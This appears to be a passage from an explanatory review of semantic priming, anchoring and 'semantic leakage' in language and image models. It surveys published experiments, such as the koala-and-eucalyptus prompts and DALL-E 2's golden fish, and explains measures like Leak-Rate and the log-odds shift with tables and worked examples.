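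The test used only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, so the model's accuracy without a misprime was 100%. Four kinds of misprime were then added. For "Munich is located in ___", the first kind was a random word, such as "Dinosaurs", and the second was the correct answer to another question of the same type, such as "Somalia". The third and hardest was a wrong answer that the model already ranked highly, such as "Prussia". The fourth separated this wrong answer from the question with 20 short neutral sentences, such as "Good to know".

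| BERT-large, correct answers after a misprime | Random word | Answer to a similar question | Highly ranked wrong answer | The same, 20 sentences earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,034 facts of the type where many subjects share an answer | 77.9% | 51.7% | 40.1% | 58.8% |
| 386 birthplaces | 88.3% | 55.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 146 common-sense facts | 47.9% | 40.4% | 17.1% | 29.4% |

Adding a random word, which shows the effect of an odd addition on its own, lowered accuracy on the first group of facts by 22 percentage points. A word of the right type lowered it by another 26, and choosing one that the model already rated as plausible lowered it by a further 12. The birthplace results are the most extreme, but they probably reflect how weakly BERT had learned those facts more than the power of a single word. BERT still completed "Secular? Quran is a ___ text" with "religious", despite the misleading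 first word.

Most of this could be contextual entrainment, because the model's wrong answer is the misprime itself. But the examples also suggest association by meaning. After "Microsoft? Lexus is owned by ___", BERT's first choice was "Microsoft" and its second was "Google", ahead of the correct "Toyota". "Google" was not in the prompt or among the top three answers without the misprime. Putting "Iron?" before a sentence about what some chains are made of brought up "steel" as well as "iron". The accuracy figures can't separate these two effects, so they are better evidence that BERT was easy to mislead than that meaning misled it.

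The format may have worsened the results. "Talk?" followed by "Birds can" looks somewhat like a question and the start of a reply, and the test gave BERT no option to leave the blank unfilled. Kassner and Schütze acknowledge that their automatic misprimes are less natural than ones they could have written by hand. In a more natural example they give, a sentence about "Tancred, regent of Antioch" and the conquest of a city, BERT also filled in "Antioch" instead of "Jerusalem".

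### GPT-3's embeddings and human reaction times

In *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3*, Digutsch and Kosinski (2023) compared a model with the 768 people in the Semantic Priming Project. They measured activation as the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prime and target, rather than from generated text. The embeddings came from an OpenAI model in the GPT-3 family that represents each word as 1,536 numbers. "Lime" and "lemon" scored 0.35, and "tourist" and "lemon" scored −0.03.

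They considered using probabilities, as Misra and colleagues did, but found that these depended on punctuation. The log-probability of "race" was −10.27 after "car" and a space, but −6.52 after "car" and a hyphen. Cosine similarity avoids this problem because each word is processed on its own. However, it is symmetric, so it treats "lime" as activating "lemon" exactly as much as "lemon" activates "lime".

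Closely associated pairs had the highest activation in both people and GPT-3, followed by loosely associated pairs and then unrelated ones. The type of pair explained 29.2% of the variation in GPT-3's scores but only 3.1% of the variation in people's reaction times. Reaction times also depend on attention and tiredness, which add variation unrelated to the words, so the difference does not mean that priming is nine times as strong in GPT-3. Digutsch and Kosinski expected the model's results to be more pronounced because of this added variation.

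They were more surprised by which pairs scored highest. Antonyms such as "introvert" and "extrovert" averaged the 68th percentile of the model's scores, and synonyms the 62nd. Words that only form a phrase, such as "mountain" and "top", averaged about the 30th. People's reaction times varied much less between these types. Misra and colleagues also found the largest effects in BERT for synonyms, antonyms and members of the same category when the sentence gave no other clue.

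Digutsch and Kosinski conclude that GPT-3 organises words more by meaning than by how often they occur together. They tested an embedding model that OpenAI built to capture similarity, which weakens this conclusion. A model that generates text may rely more on which words occur together, because it has to predict the next word, and "top" is a better guess than "hill" after "mountain". The study shows which words lie close together in an embedding space, but not how much one of them would change a model's answer.

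### Priming of sentence structure

*Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, 2026) studies priming in the text that models write, mainly structural priming, the tendency to reuse the grammatical structure of a recent sentence. For example, English speakers can describe giving with two objects in a row ("The woman gave the man the book") or with a preposition ("The woman gave the book to the man"). People who have just encountered one of these structures are more likely to use it themselves.

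Pucci and colleagues gave seven base models a complete sentence followed by the beginning of another, such as "The student sent the", and classified how the models finished it. The models came from the Phi-2, Gemma 2, EuroLLM and Qwen3 families and had 1.7 to 9 billion weights. In the unrelated condition, the two sentences shared little besides their structure. In the coherent condition, the second sentence continued with a person from the first, as in "... gave a toy to a man. The man sent the".

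These are averages over the seven models:

| Text before the unfinished sentence | Completions with a preposition | Completions with two objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| A sentence with neither structure | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| An unrelated sentence with the other structure | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| An unrelated sentence with the same structure | 27.3% | 9.0% |
| A coherent sentence with the same structure | 33.3% | 21.2% |

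The third row is the most demanding control, because there the models had also just processed a sentence about giving. Compared with this control, an unrelated prime with the same structure roughly doubled the share of two-object sentences and raised the share of prepositional ones by more than a third. Psychologists also find a larger relative increase for the rarer structure in people. Coherence then more than doubled the two-object share again and added about 6 points to the prepositional share, though in one of the seven models, Gemma-2-9B, the prepositional increase was too small to be reliable.

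The coherent sentences also repeat a noun, so the last row doesn't establish that meaning and grammar reinforce each other. Pucci and colleagues say that further work needs to separate coherence from the effect of the repeated word. Their measurements give some reason to suspect repetition. Completions that copied the structure of the prime were also closer to it in meaning and shared more words with it. The extra similarity in meaning was about the same in both conditions, at 0.07 on one embedding measure, but the extra overlap in words was two and a half times as large in the coherent condition.

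The classification is another weak point. Pucci and colleagues trained a version of BERT to label the completions and checked it against 2,700 hand-labelled completions from three of the models. It matched the hand labels in 86% to 90% of cases, but most completions had neither structure, which makes high agreement easier. In the EuroLLM-1.7B sample, only half of the completions it labelled as prepositional actually were. In the hand-labelled set, all three models used the prepositional structure more often after an unrelated prime than with no prime, but only Phi-2's increase was statistically reliable. The benefit of coherence for two-object sentences was still present in two of the three models.

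### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just considered, even if the number is irrelevant. In the best-known demonstration, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, people spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

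Psychologists often express the strength of the pull as an index:

anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The index here is 20 divided by 55, or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did.

One explanation of anchoring is that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. Another is that anchoring is related to semantic priming. In this account, considering whether the answer might be 65% brings to mind facts that fit a high number, and these facts then influence the estimate.

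The same procedure suits a language model, which can answer the question many times with each anchor. But the average answer may not show whether the anchor shifted the model's estimate or the model sometimes just copied the anchor. Suppose a model answers 30 without an anchor. If it repeats an anchor of 65 in 40 runs out of 100 and still answers 30 in the other 60, the average is 44, the same as if every answer had moved to 44. The median would distinguish the two cases, since it is 30 in the first and 44 in the second, and so would a list of the answers.

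Whether a shift towards the anchor is an error also depends on where the number came from. An asking price is some evidence of what a house is worth, so moving an estimate towards it may be reasonable, while a number from a wheel of fortune is no evidence at all. The wheel of fortune experiment is also very probably in a model's training text, perhaps with its results, so a test that reuses the original question could measure the model's memory of the experiment.

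### Where the analogy fails

The word pairs that prime people also affect models, and in both cases the effect is weaker when the rest of the sentence already points to an answer. Models resemble people much less in how long priming lasts. In people, the effect of a prime shown too briefly to notice has usually gone after half a second. An hour's pause before a model's next token would make no difference if the context stayed the same, because the keys and values that attention computed from a prime such as "yellow" would be unchanged.

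Distance in the text can matter, but how much depends on what the model has learned. When Kassner and Schütze inserted 20 neutral sentences after a misprime, the damage fell considerably for one set of facts but hardly at all for the birthplaces. A person who had read 20 sentences since "Prussia?" would be relying on a memory of the word, while BERT could still use the word itself.

Expectation also plays a different role in language models than in people. Digutsch and Kosinski point out that people in priming experiments may deliberately guess the next word, or look back afterwards for a connection between the two words. Psychologists treat both as complications because they want to measure the automatic spread of activation. A language model's output is itself a prediction, so there is no separate automatic effect for a better experiment to isolate.

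In the human experiments, an unrelated word slowed the response but didn't change it. A student who saw BREAD above DOCTOR still pressed "yes". In a language model, a shift in probabilities can change which word it writes, and therefore the rest of the answer. Users are more likely to notice this, and "priming" is a rather mild name for it. The model studies don't establish that people would do better on the same items. Kassner and Schütze assume that a person would ignore "Talk?" before a sentence about birds, which seems likely, but they did not test anyone. Pucci and colleagues also have no human completions of their sentences, though they plan to collect some.

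## Semantic leakage: what makes an influence undue

The term "semantic priming" applies whether an earlier word helps a model finish a sentence sensibly or leads it to a mistake. "Semantic leakage" applies only if the earlier word influenced the output more than it should have, so using the term requires a standard for how much influence a word ought to have.

Gonen and colleagues (NAACL 2025) define the influence of a word's meaning as "undue" if the prompt and the output are more closely related than one would expect "in natural distributions". They add that leaks often read as forced or even nonsensical, like passages in children's stories.

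### The argument behind the definition

How closely related the prompt and the output should be is a matter of degree, and Gonen and colleagues don't estimate it for their prompts. Their experiment relies on a simpler argument:

1. The concept in the prompt carries no information about the answer.
2. Adding the concept moves the output closer to it in meaning.
3. Therefore the concept has an undue influence on the output.

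If step 1 is true, the expected influence is zero, so any influence is too much. The experiment tests only step 2, by comparing the output for a test prompt that contains the concept with the output for a control prompt that doesn't. Step 1 rests on the judgement of the people who wrote the prompts. Two outside raters also compared the outputs, but they were asked which text was more closely related to the concept, not whether the connection was reasonable. Gonen and colleagues accept that some readers may find the behaviour subjective, but believe their own cases are "beyond debate".

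Step 1 holds only if the concept doesn't make the answer more likely. Chen and colleagues argue that nobody can logically infer a man's favourite food from the fact that he likes koalas, so they treat any shift towards koalas as leakage. Their argument doesn't quite establish this, because a concept can be evidence for an answer without logically implying it. A hard hat, for example, is good evidence that its wearer is a builder.

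### Koalas, gardens and cold feet

Some published examples meet this condition much better than others. In one very clear case, GPT-4o completed "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" with "eucalyptus leaves". Koalas eat little else, but people don't eat eucalyptus leaves, so no correlation between liking koalas and food preferences could make this a good answer.

An ordinary answer can also result from a leak. Meta's Llama-2-13B-chat named bamboo as the favourite food of a man who likes pandas, and cheese as the favourite food of a man who likes mice. Plenty of people love cheese, so a reader who saw only the second answer would have no reason to suspect a leak. But liking mice is no better a guide to a person's diet than liking pandas, so the influence is equally undue in both answers. It is easier to notice in the first because bamboo is an odd favourite food for a person.

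GPT-4o completed "He likes ants. His favorite food is" with ant-covered chocolate, but the prompt is ambiguous. "He likes ants" could mean that he finds them interesting or that he enjoys eating them, and the mention of food makes the second meaning more plausible. On that reading, liking ants is highly informative about his favorite food, and the answer makes sense.

GPT-4o wrote "landscape architect" for a man who likes green, and Gonen and colleagues describe this as a subtler leak. People who like green may well be a little more likely to work with plants. The paper has no data on this, and step 1 seems less secure here than for koalas.

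The doctor whose favourite song is "Stayin' Alive" is a harder case still. Instructors use this Bee Gees hit to teach cardiopulmonary resuscitation because its tempo of about 103 beats a minute falls within the recommended 100 to 120 chest compressions a minute. Doctors are therefore probably more likely than other people to have heard it at work. That is a real link between the job and the song, though hearing a song in training is a poor reason to love it. The title also suits a doctor, and the output doesn't show which link the model used. GPT-3.5 chose "Ring of Fire" for a firefighter and "Signed, Sealed, Delivered" for a postman, and only the titles connect those songs to the jobs. This makes the title seem the likelier explanation for the doctor's song too, although those answers came from a different model.

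At least one published example looks like normal use of context. After a sentence about a woman who loves music, GPT-4o wrote that her nephew was accused of stealing her vinyl collection. A music lover is much more likely than most people to own valuable records, and a thief can only steal what the victim owns, so step 1 is false here.

Idioms separate the two steps most clearly. In one prompt, a woman gets cold feet when it is her turn to speak, then stays home the next day because she has hurt a part of her body that the model must name. GPT-4o completed the sentence with "ankle". "Cold feet" here means a loss of nerve, which has no bearing on which joint she injured, so step 1 holds. Step 2 is uncertain without a control prompt, because ankles are easy to sprain and the model might have written "ankle" anyway.

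A second idiom gives a more convincing example of leakage. In a story where a woman gives a colleague "the green light" for a project, GPT-3.5 described the envelope of his invitation as "bright green to match the theme of the project". Green is an unusual colour for an envelope, and nothing in the story was green. The model wrote a reason for the colour, which makes the sentence more coherent but doesn't make the idiom any more relevant.

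In *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, Smilga (2025) tested more prompts of this kind on four small instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Sixty prompts contained either a name such as "Ivory" or a set expression such as "rose-colored glasses" and asked for a colour. One model gave white as Ivory's favourite colour, and another described a woman with rose-coloured glasses as wearing a pink T-shirt. The average Leak-Rate, the share of prompt pairs in which adding the concept moved the output closer to it, was 64% or 67%, depending on the similarity measure. A rate of 50% would mean no leakage. The average combines names and set expressions, so the rate for set expressions alone could be higher or lower.

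Smilga also found a case in which the measurement omits step 1. Given "The house was painted green. She saw a", one model continued with "green house". The second sentence can easily refer to the house in the first, so repeating its colour is justified. The continuation still counts as a leak because it is closer to "green" than the control output is.

### What a weak correlation would justify

Suppose liking yellow is slight evidence that someone drives a school bus. In an invented population, 1 worker in 500 drives one, and liking yellow doubles the odds, which seems generous.

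odds for any worker = 1/499

odds for a worker who likes yellow = 2 × 1/499 = 2/499

probability = 2/(2 + 499) = 0.4%, or about 1 in 250

Someone who guessed "school bus driver" for every worker who likes yellow would be wrong about 249 times in 250. If 1 worker in 40 were a shop assistant (also an invented figure), "shop assistant" would be a much better guess. The two guesses would be equally good only if liking yellow multiplied the odds of driving a school bus by nearly 13.

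A model that samples its words should still write "school bus driver" occasionally. If its probabilities matched this population, it would do so in about 2 of 1,000 completions when the prompt omits the colour and 4 of 1,000 when the prompt includes it. One such completion is therefore weak evidence of undue influence, but 100 of 1,000 would be far more than the correlation justifies.

The log-odds shift can express this standard as a number. Doubling the odds raises their logarithm by 0.69. If liking yellow left the proportions of all other jobs unchanged, a log-odds shift of 0.69 between "school bus driver" and any other job would be right, and anything above it would be undue. The same approach would work for green and landscape architects if somebody surveyed workers about their favourite colours. Leak-Rate records only whether an output moved towards the concept, not whether it moved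 too far.

### Writers mention details for a reason

These calculations compare the model with a population of workers. But a language model learns to predict text, and a writer who mentions a man's favourite colour often does so because it matters to the rest of the text.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that a fifth of the texts that mention a man's love of yellow just before his job do so because of the job, and that a fifth of those jobs are driving a school bus. In the remaining texts, the colour is unrelated to the job, and the earlier invented figure of 0.4% applies.

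0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.004 = 0.043

The probability is now about 4%, more than ten times the figure for real workers. A model that produced "school bus driver" this often would overestimate the link between colours and jobs in the world, but it would predict texts correctly.

This is the strongest objection to calling the influence undue, and the phrase "natural distributions" doesn't answer it. If the phrase refers to people and their jobs, the koala and yellow examples are leaks. If it refers to what people write, the answer depends on how people would continue the same prompts, and neither Gonen and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report any human completions. The comparison with children's stories slightly supports the objection, because those stories are natural texts and characters in them do have jobs that match their favourite colours.

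The instruction may have encouraged such connections. The GPT models' prompts began with "Complete the sentence:", which makes them look like a fill-in-the-blank school exercise, where the surrounding text usually supplies the clue to the answer. However, all ten Llama models also leaked, including base models that received no such instruction, so the instruction can't be the whole explanation.

The objection is stronger for open-ended requests. When asked for a story about a child named Coral, GPT-4o set it in a coastal town, with seashells, crabs and dolphins. Gonen and colleagues count this as leakage, and a real child named Coral is no more likely than any other child to spend time with crabs. But novelists choose their characters' names, and a user who supplies the name Coral may be happy with a story about the sea.

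Smilga filled in the template "The house was painted ... She saw a" with four colours and had Qwen2.5 models continue it. The smallest model wrote about a tree in the yard every time. The 7-billion-weight model wrote about a ghostly figure after charcoal black and a squirrel on the roof after chestnut brown. The smallest model did better by the Leak-Rate standard, but only because it ignored the preceding text. Smilga concludes that leakage is "not inherently negative" and can make a text richer and more varied. Gonen and colleagues likewise say that whether its effects are good or bad depends on the user and the application.

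The objection works less well for idioms. A writer who mentions cold feet is referring to the woman's nerves. If that detail is relevant, the story should continue with an excuse for missing the next speech, not an injury near her feet, unless the writer is making a pun. The objection also works badly when a user wants facts. Someone who tells a chatbot about a pet koala and then asks what to eat before a marathon wants advice suited to people, not a suggestion to eat eucalyptus.

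### A test with mismatched names

Chen and colleagues examined the more charitable version of the objection, in which the model builds a profile of the person from the little it has been told. If that explains leakage, attributing the koalas to someone else should remove most of the effect.

They wrote 246 prompts in 21 groups, such as animals followed by food, and produced three versions of each:

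| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Same person, pronouns | He likes koalas. His favorite food is |
| Same person, named | Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is |
| Different people | Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is |

This made 738 prompts. The nine models tested were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered each prompt ten times at each of three temperatures. All but Gemini are small, and none of the nine was among the leading models by late 2026.

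All nine models leaked well above the chance level of 50% when the question was about Michael. Four of them leaked more with different people than with the same person, and Chen and colleagues report that the rates barely changed overall. Small random differences would produce a near-even split like this if attribution didn't matter, whereas a strong effect of attribution should have made all nine models leak less about Michael.

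The original test set contained a few hints of this. Gonen and colleagues printed one completion in which John likes dolphins and his father is a marine biologist, and another in which a man named Ocean has a friend who lives on a houseboat. But people often share interests with their fathers and friends, so these examples separate the two people less cleanly than "Henry" and "Michael" do.

The results are also consistent with Jiang and colleagues' account of a model as an associative memory, which would recall eucalyptus after "koalas" regardless of who likes koalas.

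Chen and colleagues conclude that the experiment rules out the profile explanation. It does so only as a general explanation, since a profile of Michael can't include Henry's tastes. A profile might still contribute in particular cases, such as green and landscape architects, because an average over 246 prompts could hide a fall on some and a rise on others.

The experiment does much less to rule out the broader assumption that adjacent sentences belong together. A reader of "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is" would expect some connection or contrast between the two men, because the sentences are adjacent and similar in form. The men might be brothers, or characters in a riddle. The shortness of the prompts adds to this impression, because the sentence about koalas is half of the text the model is given. Chen and colleagues kept the prompts short on purpose, since a long natural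 text would contain many other words that could affect the answer.

Some of Gemini's replies suggest that it did look for a connection. With the usual instruction to complete the sentence, about a third of its replies were conversational. One reply to a prompt about a person's favourite food began, "This is a trick question! Horses don't eat food the way humans do". Such comments would have made Gemini's outputs look closer to the concept for reasons unrelated to leakage, so Chen and colleagues then told it to write only the missing words.

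An appendix describes a control prompt that replaces the concept with a general term, such as "animals" for "koalas", but the printed examples leave out the first sentence instead. Without that sentence, Michael is the only person in the prompt and no animal appears. A comparison with "Henry likes animals" would show how much of the shift comes from koalas in particular.

A better test of the broader assumption would be to tell the model that a computer had drawn the two sentences at random from different books. If leakage persisted, it would be hard to defend as sensible reading. It would also help to collect human completions of the same 738 prompts. People seem unlikely to write "eucalyptus" for Michael as often as the models did, but if they did, it would be hard to call the influence undue.

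*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) comes somewhat closer to removing the assumption with a different experiment. It is named after the finding that people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. The prompts told models to avoid a concept. The models largely stopped mentioning it, but their outputs stayed significantly closer to it in meaning than outputs for prompts without the concept. Since the prompts said the concept was unwanted, an attempt to use every detail can hardly explain the result. However, an instruction to avoid something also suggests what the text might otherwise have been about. For example, someone asked to describe a kitchen without mentioning the fridge may still write about cold milk.

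In the same paper, Chen and colleagues extended the idea of an unattributed concept to gender stereotypes, where a wrong association matters more than it does in the example of Michael's lunch.

### When the tone leaks

An irrelevant sentence can also affect the mood of an output. In *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025) call this expression leakage. They distinguish it from semantic leakage, which changes what a model writes about rather than how it writes.

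The 180 test prompts consist of 60 unfinished sentences, each preceded in turn by a positive, a neutral and a negative sentence. For "Her passion is", the positive sentence was about a compliment from a stranger, the neutral one about walking down a hallway, and the negative one about lost keys. A sentiment classifier then estimated whether the mood of the completion had moved towards that of the added sentence. The neutral sentences are useful because they show the effect of simply making the prompt longer.

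The distinction between content and tone is less clear in the outputs. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct completed "The painting reveals" with a faint message when the preceding sentence was about someone checking the time, and with "a dark secret about her husband's past" when it was about an angry phone call. The second completion is gloomier, but it also introduces a husband and a secret, so the content has changed too. Köprü and colleagues describe expression leakage as fundamentally different from semantic leakage in one passage and as a subclass of it in another.

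The relevance objection is especially strong here. An angry phone call followed by a painting reads like the opening of a mystery, and most writers would continue in a dark mood. The influence is easier to call undue when "I missed the morning bus again" is followed by a sentence about how some music sounded, although even there a bad morning could affect the narrator's opinion of the music.

### Hallucination and sycophancy

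A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Köprü and colleagues link hallucinations to training, which rewards statistically coherent text without enforcing factual consistency. Checking an output against the facts can reveal a hallucination, but detecting a leak requires comparing two outputs, one produced with the concept in the prompt and one without it.

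Semantic leakage and hallucination can therefore occur separately. The school bus driver is a leak but not a hallucination, since the man is invented and there is no fact to get wrong. If a lawyer asks for precedents and the model makes up a court case, that is a hallucination, even if the request contains no irrelevant word. Both occur if, for example, the name of a real economist called Forest leads a model to claim falsely that she began her career in botany. A fact-checker would catch that error without learning its cause, but would pass a true statement that the model had chosen only because of an irrelevant word.

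Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, for instance by agreeing with a mistaken opinion. It depends on what the user believes or wants, but a single word can cause leakage. A user who writes "He likes koalas" isn't hoping to hear about eucalyptus, so sycophancy doesn't explain that answer.

Requests in the first person are less clear. When a user wanted to cook with a blue pan, GPT-4o suggested blueberry pancakes, and for a white pan it suggested chicken Alfredo. The model may have been associating colours with foods, or tailoring its answer to the user's apparent preference for the colour. Starting the prompt with "I hate my blue pan" could help distinguish these explanations, because tailoring should lead the model away from blue food, while association might still lead it to suggest blueberries. In the older models that Jiang and colleagues tested, "Do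 not think of Guam" made "Guam" more likely, which is a precedent for the second result.

### The same term for image generators

Researchers used the phrase "semantic leakage" for image generators before Gonen and colleagues applied it to text. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) found that DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, often gave one object the properties of another. When prompted with "a fish and a gold ingot", for instance, it made the fish golden too.

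Rassin and colleagues take their standard for an undue influence from grammar. Each word normally has one role in the interpretation of a sentence, so if "gold" describes the ingot, it can't also describe the fish. This standard is firmer than the one for text because it doesn't require estimating how often fish are golden. But a picture of a golden fish beside a gold ingot doesn't contradict the prompt, which leaves the colour of the fish open. DALL-E 2 filled in that colour from a word that already described the ingot, much as GPT-4o filled in a job with the help of a colour. They report that the effects rarely occurred when the prompt was explicit. "A fruit bat" flying over a stadium produced only the animal, while "a bat" over a baseball stadium produced both an animal and a baseball bat in 11 of 12 images.

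They generated 12 images for each prompt and compared them with images for a slightly different control prompt. These are four of their pairs:

| Prompt | Property counted | Images with it | Control prompt | Images with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a fish and a gold ingot | golden fish | 12 | a fish and an ingot | 0 |
| a basketball near groceries | basket of groceries | 12 | a football near groceries | 5 |
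| a zebra and a street | zebra crossing | 10 | a zebra and a gravel street | 0 |
| food and a cone hat | ice-cream cone | 12 | food and a birthday hat | 0 |

The groceries example shows why a control is necessary. DALL-E 2 drew a basket in 5 of 12 images even when the prompt didn't include the word "basket", so the word can't be responsible for all 12 baskets in the original images.

Gonen and colleagues cite the zebra crossing as a parallel to the yellow example, but its control is poorer. It keeps the zebra and changes the street to gravel, where nobody would paint a crossing. The 0 out of 12 is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't establish that the zebra caused the crossings, since city streets have them anyway. Replacing the zebra with a horse and keeping the street would have been a more informative comparison.

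One prompt resembles the yellow example more closely. For "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site", DALL-E 2 drew a crane (the bird) and a construction crane. The word "crane" isn't in the prompt, so the model must have connected the description with something it had learned, just as GPT-4o connected yellow with school buses.

Later work on images has given the term a narrower meaning. *DeLeaker* (Ventura, Toker and colleagues, 2026) defines semantic leakage as the unintended transfer of related features between distinct entities, and collects 1,130 human-checked examples. One of its prompts asks for a raccoon climbing a tree and a possum walking below. A leak might give the possum a raccoon's mask. The user wants both animals in the picture, so neither is irrelevant in the way that koalas are irrelevant to Michael's food. The error is mixing up their features.

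*Follow the Flow* (2025) uses a stricter criterion in one of its experiments. The researchers took 110 prompts, each containing a word with several meanings and a second word that could suggest the wrong one. They replaced the second word with a neutral alternative and had another model check the images. They counted a leak only if the intended meaning appeared with the neutral word and disappeared with the original. Losing the intended meaning is a more definite failure than giving a man an unlikely job. By this count, the image generator Nano-Banana leaked on 26% of the prompts. The open models FLUX-dev and FLUX-schnell leaked on 79% and 94%, but the researchers had adapted their method for Nano-Banana, whose internal workings are not public, so the difference may partly reflect the method.

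## Measuring leakage, and what the measurements show

An answer such as "eucalyptus leaves" is only one example of leakage. To measure how common leakage is, researchers give a model many prompts with and without an irrelevant concept and count how often including the concept makes the answer more closely related to it. Gonen and colleagues designed this procedure, and most later studies follow it.

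### The procedure

1. Choose a concept with clear associations, such as "koalas".
2. Write a test prompt that contains the concept ("He likes koalas. His favorite food is") and a control prompt that doesn't ("His favorite food is").
3. Have the model complete both prompts several times.
4. Delete any part of the prompt that the model repeated, and keep only the text up to the first full stop.
5. Compute how similar each output is in meaning to the concept, usually with embeddings.
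6. Record which of the two outputs is closer to the concept, and average the results over all pairs.

The fourth step prevents some false positives. An output that began by repeating "He likes koalas" would be close to "koalas" whatever food it then named. Cutting at the first full stop also helps because the Llama models often continued with sentences unrelated to the prompt.

The average in the last step is the Leak-Rate. Each pair of outputs gets a score:

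score = 1 if similarity(concept, test output) > similarity(concept, control output)

score = 0 if similarity(concept, test output) < similarity(concept, control output)

score = 0.5 if the two are equal

Suppose a researcher compares ten pairs. The test output is closer to the concept in seven, the control output is closer in two, and the outputs are identical in one. The scores add up to 7 + 0 + 0.5 = 7.5, so the Leak-Rate is 7.5/10, or 75%.

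This doesn't mean that the concept affected 75% of the answers. Without any leakage, the test output would still be closer to the concept about half the time by luck. If the concept affects a share s of the pairs and the rest split evenly, then

Leak-Rate = s + (1 − s)/2, so s = 2 × Leak-Rate − 1

A Leak-Rate of 75% would then correspond to an effect on half of the pairs. The conversion is rough, because a concept can also push some answers away from itself, but it is better than reading 75% as the share of pairs affected.

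### The size of the effect

Leak-Rate records the direction of each difference and ignores its size. A test similarity of 0.31 against a control similarity of 0.30 counts as much as 0.90 against 0.10. A model would score 100% if every answer moved only slightly towards the concept.

The log-odds shift does measure size. For two possible answers, A and B, it is

log-odds shift = log [P(A)/P(B)] with the test prompt − log [P(A)/P(B)] with the control prompt

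Suppose a model gives "eucalyptus" a probability of 0.1% and "pizza" 20% after the control prompt. After the test prompt, it gives "eucalyptus" 4% and "pizza" 16%. The odds of "eucalyptus" against "pizza" have risen from 1:200 to 1:4, a factor of 50. The log-odds shift is the natural logarithm of 50, about 3.9.

Leak-Rate would barely register this change. If "pizza" is the most probable answer in both cases, greedy decoding produces a tie. At a temperature of 1, about 4 test outputs in 100 would mention eucalyptus. If the other 96 split evenly, the Leak-Rate would be 52%.

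To use the log-odds shift, researchers need access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide, and they have to choose the two answers in advance. The koala example would give a much smaller shift if the chosen answers were "salad" and "pizza". Chen and colleagues used the measure in their gender experiments, where the two answers are easier to choose. For each answer, they added up the probabilities of several tokens, such as "She", "she" and "Female", then added a tiny constant (10^−10) to avoid dividing by zero. They could apply the measure only to four base models, because the instruction-tuned ones gave these words almost no probability directly after the first sentence. Therefore, almost everything known about leakage between concepts like animals and foods comes from Leak-Rate.

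### Results for 13 GPT and Llama models

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts by hand, with concepts from categories such as colours, animals, foods, songs and occupations, as well as idioms. They tested three OpenAI models and ten Llama models from Meta, all from 2023 or 2024. Each model completed each prompt ten times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5), for a total of 4,360 completions per model.

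They measured similarity with BERTScore, which compares the tokens of two texts, and with SentenceBERT and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which each turn a whole text into one embedding. The table gives the Leak-Rates in percent. Where there are two figures, the first is for the base model and the second for its instruction-tuned version.

| Model | BERTScore | SentenceBERT | OpenAI embeddings |
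|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.3 | 68.6 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | 70.8 | 61.2 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 70.4 | 85.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8 / 72.6 | 64.9 / 71.7 | 72.8 / 77.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4 / 71.5 | 65.1 / 65.2 | 73.6 / 78.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9 / 75.4 | 63.2 / 66.8 | 75.9 / 78.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6 / 78.1 | 65.9 / 68.8 | 75.5 / 81.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6 / 76.3 | 68.1 / 71.2 | 75.2 / 77.3 |

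All 39 scores are above 50%, ranging from 61.2% to 85.5%. By the rough conversion above, the concept affected about 20% to 70% of the pairs.

That range is so wide partly because the score depends heavily on the similarity measure. GPT-4's Leak-Rate is 61% or 84% for the same outputs, depending on the measure. The ranking of the models changes too. Llama 3 8B Instruct leaks most by BERTScore, Llama 2 7B Chat by SentenceBERT, and GPT-3.5 by OpenAI's embeddings. Only OpenAI's embeddings give all three OpenAI models higher scores than every Llama model. Gonen and colleagues suspect that something in the training of these embeddings distorts the comparison, but OpenAI hasn't published how it trained them.

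Leak-Rates are therefore comparable only when they use the same prompts and the same similarity measure. Smilga compared a SentenceBERT score of 80.6% for a Qwen model with the 71.7% of Llama 2 7B Chat and concluded that the Qwen family may be more prone to leakage, but the two studies used different versions of SentenceBERT.

Köprü and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They consider it ill-defined to compare a single word, such as "koalas", with a phrase or sentence, because this assumes that words and sentences occupy comparable parts of the embedding space. The objection is weaker than it sounds, since the same mismatch affects both outputs and the procedure uses only the difference between them. The mismatch would matter if the added concept also made the outputs consistently longer or shorter.

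### Instruction tuning and temperature

The instruction-tuned Llama models leaked more than their base versions in all five pairs and by all three measures, though the difference for Llama 2 13B was sometimes tiny. Gonen and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that this happens because instruction tuning rewards answers that seem informative. A concept in the prompt is an easy source of specific detail, such as "bamboo" rather than "pizza".

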